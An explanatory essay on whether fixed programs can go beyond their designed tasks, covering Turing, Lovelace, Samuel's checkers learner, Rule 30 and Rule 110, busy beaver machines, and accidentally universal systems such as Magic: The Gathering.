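# Whether a simple programmed device can go beyond the tasks it was built for, and how one would tell from its hardware and software

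## What would it mean for a device to go beyond its task?

A programmed device is a machine that follows a list of instructions to turn inputs, such as key presses, into outputs, such as pictures on a screen. Pocket calculators, lift controllers and game consoles are programmed devices, and so are the computers behind chatbots. Most have a particular job. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued over whether such a machine can do anything more than its makers put into it. The argument mixes the question of what the machine can do with the question of how anyone could find out, including how much an engineer could learn by opening the case and reading the program instead of watching the machine at work.

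### The parts of a device

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared the digital computer to a human clerk who does calculations. The clerk has paper to write on and a book of rules that he may not depart from. The machine has a store, which serves as both the paper and the rule book; an executive unit, which performs single operations such as adding; and a control, which makes the machine follow the instructions in the right order. Each instruction is a string of digits. In Turing's example, 6809430217 means that the machine should add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302 and put the result in 4302. The final 17 specifies addition. Other instructions make the next step depend on what the store holds. For example, if position 4505 contains 0, the machine goes to the instruction in position 6707, and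 otherwise it continues in order.

A device is its hardware and program together, with fixed channels for input and output. The hardware is the physical parts, including the memory, which holds numbers. Engineers measure memory in bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1) and in bytes of eight bits. The program is the list of instructions. Input is whatever reaches the machine from outside through the channels its hardware provides, and output is whatever leaves through them. Someone who solders in a second memory chip or a radio has made a different device. Without some rule like this, there is no limit to what a device can do, since almost anything can do almost anything if enough parts are added.

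The line between hardware and program is less clear than these definitions suggest. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1978 that the distinction is only practical, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. Engineers wired some early programs directly into the machine, and professionals may disagree about what counts as software and what counts as hardware. For most purposes here, it is enough that somebody could write the instructions down.

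One more notion, state, does a good deal of work. Turing's illustration was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. The position of the wheel is the machine's state, the lever is its input and the lamp its output. A short table describes the machine completely:

| Wheel now at | Next position, lever free | Next position, lever stopping the wheel | Lamp |
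|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

The state of a device with a memory is the complete contents of its memory and registers at one moment. Registers are a few small cells inside the processor that hold the numbers in use. The number of possible states grows very fast with the size of the memory. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup>.

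### An example: a handheld game

A hypothetical handheld game machine has a joystick, a small screen, 1,024 bits (128 bytes) of working memory and a 4,096-byte program on a chip that the processor can read but not alter. These sizes are close to those of late-1970s home consoles. The machine plays one game, in which the player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in the air and knock bricks out of a wall. Sixty times a second, the program checks the joystick, calculates the new positions and redraws the picture. One byte of memory holds the ball's column and another its row. A few more hold its speed, the score and the bat's position, and a row of bits records which bricks are still standing. The memory can hold 2<sup>1,024</sup> different patterns, a number with 309 digits.

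The handheld has a fixed program, meaning instructions that do not change while the device is in use, but its behaviour is not fixed, because the contents of its memory may change. A push to the left moves the bat, unless the bat is already at the edge, in which case nothing happens. On the title page the same push might choose a slower ball. The program's 4,096 bytes and the push are the same in every case, and only the contents of the memory differ. Even the wheel behaves this way, since with the lever free the lamp will come on next if the wheel stands at 2 and will stay off if it stands at 1. Turing used a comparison to explain instructions that a machine obeys over and over. A mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning can ask him each day, or she can pin up one notice in the hall that works whether or not the shoes are ready, telling him to call for them and to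 destroy the notice once he has them.

A device that only ever runs the same program does not necessarily do the same thing every time. Some devices' programs can also change. Turing's computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so it could in principle overwrite them, and a phone gains a new program whenever its owner installs an app.

### Programs that nobody wrote

A person wrote every instruction in the handheld. That is not true of a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and applies a simple rule $f$ to the total, for instance replacing it by zero if it is negative:

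$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $y$ goes to other units. The multipliers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights, and the offset $b$ usually counts as one of them. The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks with the same arrangement of units but different weights can do entirely different things.

Training is the procedure that sets the weights. It starts with more or less arbitrary values, feeds in an example, compares the output with the wanted output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a single unit has one weight, 0.5, and no offset or rule $f$. Given the input 2, it produces 1, but the wanted answer is 3, so the squared error is 4. By calculus, the error changes at a rate of −8 as the weight increases, so the weight should go up. Raising it by a twentieth of 8, or 0.4, brings the weight to 0.9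 and the output to 1.8. Further rounds move the weight towards 1.5, which gives exactly 3. Training a large network repeats this calculation over billions of weights and a very large number of examples. People choose the arrangement of the units, the examples and the measure of error, but not the individual weights.

After training, the weights no longer change, and engineers call them frozen. The network is then a fixed program in the sense just given. It consists of a fairly short piece of ordinary code that multiplies and adds, and a very long list of numbers that the code uses. Neither changes while the network runs. A conversation with a chatbot changes only the state, which includes the text the network works on and the intermediate results in the computer's memory. If the company later trains the network further, it makes a new program, much as if it had put a new chip in the handheld.

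Makers differ in how much they know about their own products. The AI company Anthropic makes the Claude language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), such models work out their own strategies for solving problems during training, and these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Turing wanted his discussion to cover a similar case, in which a machine works but its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental."

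### Tasks and capabilities

To judge whether a device goes beyond its task, one must first identify the task, which is not found among the device's parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the intention behind a computing system, a state of mind outside the system, from the specification, which sets out what the system must do to satisfy that intention. In its example, the intention is somebody's wish for a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. The specification requires a blacklist of call-centre numbers, regular updates to the list, and a check of each incoming call against it. A specification is a standard of correctness, so if the app and the specification disagree, the app is at fault. A device can therefore depart from its task simply by being broken, which few people would call an achievement. For example, if the handheld's ball passes straight through the wall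 because a programmer mistyped a number, the device has done something outside its specification.

A trained network's task is harder to identify. Training might reward only correct guesses about the next word of a text, while the company selling the network wants an assistant that answers tax questions. A network that writes a decent sonnet has gone beyond answering tax questions, but it is less obvious whether it has gone beyond predicting words. People who disagree about what it was built for may only be using different standards.

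A capability, by contrast, belongs to the device. It is a task the device would perform under some input it can receive, whether or not anyone has tried that input. The handheld may well have capabilities that no player has ever come across. Researchers who measure language models often want something stricter. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability by average performance:

$$\text{average of } s(q, w) \geq \tau$$

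Here $s(q, w)$ is the model's score for some behaviour when it meets question $q$ in wording $w$, and the average runs over a range of questions and wordings. If the behaviour is adding two-digit numbers, the score might be 1 for a correct sum and 0 for a wrong one. The model has the capability if its average score stays clearly above a baseline $\tau$ and small changes of wording make no real difference. A model that adds correctly only after one peculiar sentence lacks the capability by this standard but has it by the broader definition. The stricter standard suits a buyer who wants to know what a product does reliably, while the broader one suits someone worried about misuse, who has reason to care about the peculiar sentence. The same paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal numbers as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model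 would need further training to acquire it.

On the broader definition, a device's capabilities include everything it would do under some input, so no device can ever exceed them. This is true by definition, so we learn nothing about machines from it. It is more interesting to compare a device's capabilities with its task.

### Four senses of "going beyond"

People who say that a machine went beyond what its makers put into it can mean at least four things.

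People who say a device went beyond its task may mean that it produced a result its designers didn't foresee. Suppose the handheld game's rules for bouncing and scoring combine so that a ball that slips through a gap gets trapped above the wall, where it keeps knocking out bricks without the player's help. No designer thought of this, though each rule works exactly as written. This meaning must be applied carefully, because designers fail to foresee almost everything in detail. The designers of a pocket calculator never considered what 7,318 times 4,506 comes to, but they knew the display would show the product, so the answer surprises nobody.

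A second meaning is that people use the device for something its designers did not intend, as when someone opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver. Two children could use the handheld to decide who goes first by pressing pause without looking and checking whether the ball has stopped in the left or right half of the screen. The children have given the handheld a new purpose, but its behaviour has not changed, and its designers could have predicted every frame.

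A device takes on a new task when, without any change to its built-in program, it does a job that somebody specified only after it left the factory. It can do so because the description of the job arrives as input. For example, the owner of a programmable calculator can key in a sequence of steps for working out loan repayments, which the calculator stores as data and carries out on demand. The handheld as described has no obvious way to accept such a description, though it might have a less obvious one, as any device might.

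Finally, people may mean that the machine understands what its numbers stand for, beyond manipulating them correctly. In the handheld, one byte stands for the column of a ball to the programmer and the player, but it is hard to see in what sense it does so to the handheld. People disagree about whether a chatbot that discusses balls fluently understands them, partly because they do not agree on what would count as understanding. Turing thought the related question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a test of whether a machine could pass for a human being in typed conversation. Many philosophers have not accepted the test as a substitute for the question.

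A device can qualify in one of these senses and fail in the others. The trapped ball is an unforeseen result, but nobody has given the handheld a new purpose or task, and nobody would say it understands what bricks are. Drawing lots is an unintended use, but nothing about it is surprising. The programmable calculator takes on new tasks, which is what its makers sold it to do. Understanding is also independent of the other senses. If an engineer set out to build a machine that understands English and succeeded, the machine would be doing exactly what it was built to do. An argument that begins with surprising output and ends with understanding therefore moves from one sense to another, and it needs a further premise to do so.

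### What the parts might reveal

The second question is what one can learn about a device's capabilities by inspecting its hardware, memory, program or weights rather than watching its outputs. Anyone who has the wheel's table can work out what the lamp will do for any sequence of lever movements, and Turing pointed out that the same holds in principle for every machine of this type, however large. A complete table for the handheld would need at least 2<sup>1,024</sup> rows. The program that generates the table fits on a few sheets of paper, but someone can have those sheets without knowing what is in the table. A network's weights are likewise a complete description of what it computes, but Anthropic reports that it does not understand how its own models do most of what they do, even though it has their weights.

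Watching a device does not always reveal how it works. Turing remarked that an observer cannot normally tell whether a computer has an instruction equivalent to throwing a die, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π looks much the same from outside. Reading the program would show the difference at once.

How much inspection can show also depends on the claim. One input that produces a behaviour is enough to show that a device is capable of it, but showing that it is not requires ruling out every input it could receive, which for the handheld means every possible sequence of joystick movements. The sense of going beyond matters too. Whether a result was unforeseen or a use unintended is partly a fact about the makers, and the evidence for it is in their notes and specifications, since examining a chip will not show what its designer failed to think of. Whether a device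 can take on new tasks seems to be a fact about the device itself, which its circuits and code should in some way settle. People disagree about whether inner workings matter at all to understanding, or whether good enough behaviour would suffice.

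## Can a fixed program produce results its author did not foresee?

Of the four senses of going beyond a task, producing an unforeseen result looks the easiest to satisfy, and people have argued about it the longest. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, with her own notes, which were longer than the article. The Engine was a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. It would have stored numbers on columns of toothed wheels and taken its instructions from punched cards.

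### Lovelace's statement

Lovelace began Note G, the last of her notes, by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine could do. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She described its role as helping people make available "what we are already acquainted with".

Lovelace believed the Engine could tell people something new, although a quick reading of this passage suggests otherwise. In the preceding note, she pointed out that the Engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the moon's motion. Astronomers had published rival calculations of about 295 numbers that describe its irregularities, and only 101 agreed exactly. An engine that made no errors could have supplied the correct values, which nobody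 knew at the time.

Most of the rest of Note G sets out a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions (1/6, −1/30, 1/42 and so on) that appears in many formulas. Lovelace worked out that 25 operation cards would be enough to calculate any number of terms, because the Engine could reuse the cards. At certain points it would take one of two courses, depending on whether a result was zero. The Engine could therefore calculate numbers that nobody knew in advance, as long as somebody knew the method. Read this way, her statement is about where the method comes from.

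### Turing's two replies

Turing took up the statement in his 1950 article. He thought the best version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he replied that machines frequently surprised him. He explained that he tended to work out hastily what a machine would do, taking risks such as assuming that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and had forgotten the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He expected his critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. His answer was that finding anything surprising takes the same creative act, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine.

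Turing thought the view that machines can never surprise us rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that anyone who grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. But a programmer who has written every line of a program, and so knows its rules, may still not know what follows from them.

A year later, Turing went further in a BBC broadcast, quoted in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021). If a program led a machine to do something interesting and unanticipated, he said, "I should be inclined to say that the machine had originated something". He preferred this to the view that the behaviour was implicit in the program and all the originality belonged to the programmer.

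Turing's second reply was that a machine can learn. He proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of trying to write a more complex program that imitates an adult's. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. Abramson (2008) argues in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* that learning machines mattered to Turing chiefly as an answer to Lovelace.

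Turing argued that a machine can learn new rules even if its fixed program describes how it will react whatever happens to it. The rules it learns, he said, are more modest and hold only temporarily. He compared the permanent rules to the Constitution of the United States, under which Congress can pass and repeal laws. In a device like the handheld game, the permanent rules would be stored on the program chip and the learned ones in working memory.

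### Surprise and originality

Delacroix objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise. Surprise is neither enough for originality nor required for it. A rainbow can surprise someone without trying to originate anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising anyone, because everyone expected it of her. Surprise depends on what the observer expected, so people who calculate badly will often be surprised.

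Delacroix distinguishes trivial surprises from those that change people's understanding. Trivial ones, like Turing's voltages, come from people's limited ability to store and process information. Her example of the other kind is a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, in 2016. No expert had anticipated the move, the 37th of the game, and it led strong players to revise assumptions about strategy that nearly all of them shared. Even so, she denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of a vast number that the rules allow, and it was the experts who originated something when they saw what the move called into question. On her account, originating something requires interpreting what other people expect and challenging it in a way they can still follow.

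Her point about surprise is hard to dispute, and it counts against Turing's first reply as a reply to Lovelace. The argument about AlphaGo seems weaker. The players already had the rules, but every theorem of geometry also follows from known axioms, and few people would say that a geometer who proves a new one has merely made available what everyone knew. Interpreting other people's expectations may well be necessary for originality in the full sense, but it requires understanding, and a machine with no understanding could still produce results that nobody foresaw.

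### The checkers program

Ten years after Turing's article, the argument resumed in the journal *Science*, this time over a program that had actually learned. In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought this might make them dangerous as well as effective. His examples included game-playing programs. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, published a refutation that September, writing that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Yet Samuel had reported in 1959 that his own program learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could after eight or ten hours of play.

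The program chose a move by looking a few moves ahead. It could not look as far as the end of the game, so it needed some way to judge the positions at which it stopped, and for this it used a score:

$$\text{score} = w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + \dots + w_kf_k$$

Each $f$ is a feature of the position, such as how many more moves one side has available than the other, or how well a side controls the centre of the board. Each $w$ is a weight for how much that feature counts. The program picked the move that would leave it best off if the opponent always made the reply that was worst for the program. Samuel listed 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. The program also counted the pieces on each side, and Samuel gave this count a heavy weight that the program could not alter.

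He did not know what the other weights should be, so he had the program find them. It scored a position twice, once directly with the formula and once by looking ahead and carrying back the score of the position it expected to reach. The second score is usually more reliable because it accounts for the next few moves. If the two disagree, the weights are probably wrong.

Suppose, in a simplified case with two features, that mobility has a weight of 2 and centre control a weight of 1. In some position the program is 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind on centre control, so the direct score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. Looking ahead gives 7, so the direct score was too low. Mobility raised the score and should count for more, while centre control lowered it and should count for less. Samuel's program set the weights from many such comparisons, keeping a running record of how well each feature's sign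 matched the sign of the error. A feature that repeatedly had the worst record went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the next feature on the list replaced it.

The learner practised against a second copy of the program, which kept its weights fixed during a game. If the learner won, the copy adopted the learner's weights. If the learner lost three times, the program set the learner's largest weight to zero to get it unstuck.

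Samuel and Wiener were both right about what the program did, but they disagreed about what "put in" means. Every weight the program ended up with followed from Samuel's instructions and the games it had played, so in that sense he had put all of them in. But he did not know what the good weights would be, just as someone can write down axioms without knowing the theorems that follow from them. Wiener's claim was that a machine could transcend limitations of its designer, and the program did so by playing checkers better than Samuel, who was not very good at the game.

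Samuel had a stronger point about aims. He wrote that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. That was true of his program. It became better than he was at its task, but he had chosen the task, decided that the program should try to win, and set the piece count as the fixed standard by which it judged everything else. The program could choose among the features on his list but not invent a new one, and Samuel admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory way to make it do so.

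### A rule with eight entries

A program does not need to learn, or to be long, for its results to be unforeseen. Imagine an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. To make the next row, look at each cell together with its left and right neighbours, and find the new value in this table:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
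| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read as a binary number, the bottom line is 30, so Stephen Wolfram, who studied rules of this type in the early 1980s, called it Rule 30. The entire rule would fit into one of the handheld's 4,096 bytes. Starting from a single 1 with zeros on both sides, it gives these rows:

```
     1
    111
   11001
  1101111
 110010001
11011110111
```

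Anyone can check the rows by hand. The second row is 111 with zeros on either side, and the third row follows from it. The cell just left of the first 1 has the pattern 001, which gives 1. The next three cells have 011, 111 and 110, which give 1, 0 and 0, and the cell just past the last 1 has 100, which gives 1. The third row is therefore 11001.

As the triangle grows, regular diagonal stripes form along its left side, while the middle and the right look like noise. The column directly under the first 1 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram's company used this column for years to generate random numbers in its Mathematica software. In 2019 he was still offering prize money to anyone who could prove that the column never settles into a repeating cycle.

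Now change the table so that every pattern except 000 gives 1. The rows become 1, 111, 11111 and so on, a solid triangle that anyone can predict for ever. The two tables are the same size and equally easy to read, and it is not obvious from looking at them that one is dull and the other is not. This is a different situation from Turing's voltages. Someone who takes every care and makes no mistakes will still, as far as anyone knew when Wolfram offered his prizes, have to work through the rows to find out what is in them. (Another of the prizes was for showing whether there is a substantially quicker way.)

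### The busy beaver

Rule 30 runs for ever. Other programs stop, but it can be extraordinarily hard to find out how long they take. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned this problem into a contest among Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers that Turing had described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that is over one cell at a time, and a short table of instructions. In Radó's contest every cell starts at 0, and machines compete against others with the same number of states. Among the machines that eventually halt, the winner is the one that takes the most steps, and its step count is called the busy beaver number for that number of states. It is 6 for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four.

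In September 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine with five:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, stay in D |
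| E | write 1, move right, halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

The machine starts in state A. Its first four steps write four 1s in a row and leave the head over the third. The next three move the head left and erase two of the 1s. The machine keeps sweeping back and forth over a slowly growing stretch of tape until it reads a 0 in state E. It stops there, at step 47,176,870, with 4,098 1s on the tape. A laptop can run all of these steps in under a second.

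It took about 35 years, until 2024, to prove that no other five-state machine beats this one. The result was the first new busy beaver number determined in over 40 years. There are more than 60 trillion possible tables with five states. Even after skipping those that differ only in ways that do not matter, such as the names of the states, the bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Running a machine that halts will eventually show that it does, but a machine that has not halted after a billion steps may halt on the next one, and no single method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. The collaboration, made up largely of volunteers, wrote its proof in Coq, software that checks every step of an argument.

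One reason for the difficulty is that a small machine can contain a hard mathematical problem. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A программer can easily write a program that searches for an exception and halts if it finds one. Someone who wrote that program in 1950 could have understood every line without knowing whether it would ever halt. We now know that it would not, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The program itself did not change, which supports Delacroix's point that surprise is a fact about the observer.

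### Six states

Nobody knows the busy beaver number for six states. The longest known run that halts was 436 steps in 1964. By 2022 the record was so large that mathematicians could write it only as a tower of powers, $10^{10^{10^{\cdots}}}$, more than 15 tens high. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys raised the tower to about 11 million tens and broke that record nine days later, Quanta Magazine (2025) reported. The height of the new tower is itself a tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower of about eight tens. "I keep on being surprised," the computer scientist William Gasarch told the magazine.

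The record is only a lower limit, and one obstacle to finding the true value is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which researchers singled out in June 2024. Dos Santos and colleagues give exact rules for what it does, and these come down to simple arithmetic on two numbers. Call them $n$ and $c$, and start with $n = 4$ and $c = 0$. If $n$ is even, add 2 to $c$ and replace $n$ with $1.5n + 2$. If $n$ is odd, subtract 1 from $c$ and replace $n$ with $1.5n + 1.5$. The machine halts if $n$ is ever odd when $c$ is 0. The first few rounds go like this:

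| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 4 | 8 | 14 | 23 | 36 | 56 | 86 | 131 | 198 |
| $c$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

If odd and even values of $n$ come up about equally often, $c$ gains half a point per round on average, and the higher it climbs, the less likely it is ever to return to 0. So Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. People who hunt these machines call it "probviously" non-halting, but no one has proved it. John Conway showed in 1972 that no general procedure can settle all questions of a closely related type, though someone may still find the answer to this one.

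AI has sped up the work considerably. On 8 September 2026, 964 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines once. By the end of the month there were 797, and BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026) credited much of the progress to AI solvers. The count had fallen to 608 by 30 October, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. That same month, Dos Santos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described a system built on the company's Gemini models that analysed eleven undecided machines nobody had properly analysed before. The system guessed what each machine was doing from recordings of its runs, without using its instruction table, and then proved that the guesses were exactly right. All eleven follow rules of the same general kind as Antihydra's, and it is still unknown whether any of them halts.

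### From complicated output to ability

The busy beaver results show that a person can write every instruction in a program, even a short one, without knowing what it will do. Turing's surprises may have come from his hurried calculations, but haste cannot explain why a program whose instruction table has only ten entries occupied mathematicians for 35 years.

Lovelace's defenders more or less have to accept that a fixed program can produce results its author did not foresee, since she expected the Engine to produce numbers that nobody knew. They can still hold that a machine does only what people "know how to order", but Samuel's checkers program makes this somewhat harder to defend. He knew how to order a search for good weights, but he did not know the weights. If ordering a search counts as ordering whatever the search finds, her statement is true of every program and no longer rules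 anything out. If it does not count, the checkers program is a counterexample.

A stronger objection is that complicated output may not be useful. The five-state machine starts from a blank tape, takes no input and does the same thing every time, and nobody has a use for the 4,098 1s it leaves behind. Most useful tasks require the right response to each of many different inputs. A long or disorderly run is no evidence that a machine could add two numbers, let alone take on new work by carrying out any computation described to it, as a universal machine does. The middle column of Rule 30 did become useful, but only because Wolfram noticed that it looked random and had a use for random numbers. Samuel's program did gain a useful ability, but it was the one he had built the program to gain.

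## Can a device built for one job be made to do another?

A machine with a fixed program can take on new tasks. Each Turing machine in the busy beaver contest has its own table of instructions and does one thing. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a single machine that can do the work of any other Turing machine without any change to its own table.

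### Turing's universal machine

His starting point was that anyone can copy out a table of instructions as a line of text. One of his examples is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately, leaving a blank cell after each:

| State | Cell holds | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | nothing | right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | 1 | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | right | 1 |

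In Turing's notation, DA stands for state 1, DAA for state 2 and so on. D alone stands for a blank, DC for 0 and DCC for 1. The first row of the table becomes DADDCRDAA, which breaks up into DA (in state 1), D (on a blank), DC (write 0), R (move right) and DAA (go to state 2). The other rows become similar strings, and semicolons separate the rows.

The universal machine starts with this text on its tape. After the text it writes a snapshot of the machine it is imitating, which records that machine's tape, the position of its head and its state. The first snapshot is DAD, for state 1 over a blank. The universal machine then repeats the following steps:

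1. It finds the latest snapshot and marks the state and the symbol under the head.
2. It works back through the instructions, comparing the beginning of each with the marked part, until it finds a match.
3. It marks the rest of that instruction, which gives the symbol to write, the move and the next state.
4. If the instruction writes a 0 or a 1, it prints that digit as part of the result.
5. It copies the snapshot to the end of the tape with the necessary changes, and erases its marks.

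In the example, the first instruction matches, so the machine prints 0 and writes the new snapshot DCDAAD, which represents a 0 followed by state 2 over a blank. The universal machine only matches and copies in this way. Its own table contains nothing about alternating 0s and 1s, and with a different description on the tape, the same table would do a different job.

A fixed program therefore need not be a narrow one. The handheld's program simulates a bat and a ball, so whatever the player does, the result is more of the same game. The universal machine's program can read a description of any Turing machine and do what that machine would do. Phones and laptops work on the same principle, so they can run programs their makers never saw. More surprisingly, some systems have this ability even though their designers were not trying to build a computer.

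### How small a universal machine can be

One might expect a universal machine to need a large table. The American mathematician Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small one could be, and in the early 1960s the computer scientists Minsky and Watanabe competed to find the smallest, as Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, recount. Minsky's machine of 1962 had seven states and four symbols. The following machines, which Yokoyama (2026), in *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines*, lists, are the smallest known:

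| States | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 18 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Entries in the table | 36 | 27 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 27 | 30 |

No machine with only one state is universal, and neither is any machine with two symbols and two or three states, at least if one of its instructions must be to halt. Much is unknown about the sizes between these and the ones in the table. For instance, the bbchallenge Collaboration lists as an open question whether any machine with five states and two symbols is universal.

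### Rule 110

A rule for updating a row of cells can also be universal. Rule 110 differs from Rule 30 in three of its eight entries:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if its right-hand neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. Wolfram suspected by 1985 that the rule was universal, and in the 1990s he asked his assistant Matthew Cook to look into it. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, Cook became increasingly convinced after a few months that nobody would ever prove it. Wolfram insisted that he keep trying, and in 1994 Cook found the main parts of a proof. He published it ten years later as *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

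Rule 110 has no head or tape, so Cook used gliders instead, which are small patterns that travel across a regular background and can change when they collide. With them he built a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system. It has a string of Ys and Ns, and a list of further strings that it cycles through in order, moving to the next item at every step. At each step it removes the first letter of its string. If that letter was Y, it adds the current item on the list to the end, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Suppose the list is NY, Y and the starting string is YN. The first step removes the Y and adds NY, which gives NNY. The next two steps remove an N each and leave Y. The fourth removes the Y and adds the second item, which gives Y again.

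Systems of this kind can imitate any Turing machine, though this is not at all obvious. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a complete recipe for translating a Turing machine into a tag system, and the tag system into a starting row of 0s and 1s. The middle of the row holds the tag system's string. An endlessly repeating pattern to the right holds its list, and a different repeating pattern to the left supplies gliders that fix newly added letters in place. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the Turing machine halts.

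The endless patterns on both sides are a weakness. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody has shown that Rule 110 is universal when it starts from a row with a finite number of 1s. Still, the patterns are simple repetitions, and the rule's eight entries stay the same whatever the row is computing.

### Universal by accident

Nobody designed Rule 110 to be a computer; it is one of the 256 possible tables of its type. Gwern Branwen's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* (2012) lists other systems that unexpectedly turned out to be universal, including the single processor instruction mov, which only copies a number from one place to another.

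An instruction that only copies data can also be used to compute. To test whether two numbers x and y are equal, a processor can copy 0 into memory cell number x, copy 1 into cell number y, and then copy out the contents of cell x. The result is 1 if the numbers are equal, because the 1 has replaced the 0, and 0 otherwise. A long enough list of such copies can do the work of any program, as long as the processor returns to the top of the list whenever it reaches the end. Branwen notes that mov, the x86 copy instruction, is enough to play the video game Doom.

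Presentation software is another example. Tom Wildenhain built a Turing machine in PowerPoint from 1,600 animations and 700 shapes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024). Someone has to keep clicking to run it, but there is only one thing to click at each step.

The card game Magic: The Gathering is the best example of such a construction. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick built a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols inside an ordinary two-player game (*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, 2019).

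Creature tokens serve as the memory. Each token stands for one cell of the tape, and its type stands for the symbol in the cell, so the construction uses 18 types, from Aetherborn to Sliver. Each token has a toughness, and it dies if this falls to 0. The toughness shows how far the cell is from the head. It is 2 for the cell under the head and rises by 1 with each cell further away. Green tokens are to the left of the head and white ones to the right.

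Each rule of the Turing machine is a Magic card. Rotlung Reanimator creates a black Zombie whenever a Cleric dies, but other cards let a player change the words on it. After three changes, one copy creates a white Sliver of toughness 2 whenever an Aetherborn dies, which represents the rule "if the cell holds symbol 1, write symbol 18 and move left." The machine has two states and 18 symbols, so it needs 36 such cards, seven of which are copies of Xathrid Necromancer, a similar card.

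A step of the computation takes three or four turns, in which one player, Alice, has to play particular cards. The first is Infest, which lowers every creature's toughness by 2 until the end of the turn. This kills only the token under the head, and its death sets off the matching rule. Next, Cleansing Beam adds 2 to the toughness of every token on the side that the head is moving away from. Soul Snuffers then takes 1 from every token. Suppose the head is over an Aetherborn, with a green Basilisk to its left and a white Elf to its right:

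| After | Basilisk (green) | Aetherborn | Sliver (white) | Elf (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Infest | 3 | dead | 2 | 3 |
| Cleansing Beam | 3 | – | 4 | 5 |
| Soul Snuffers | 2 | – | 3 | 4 |

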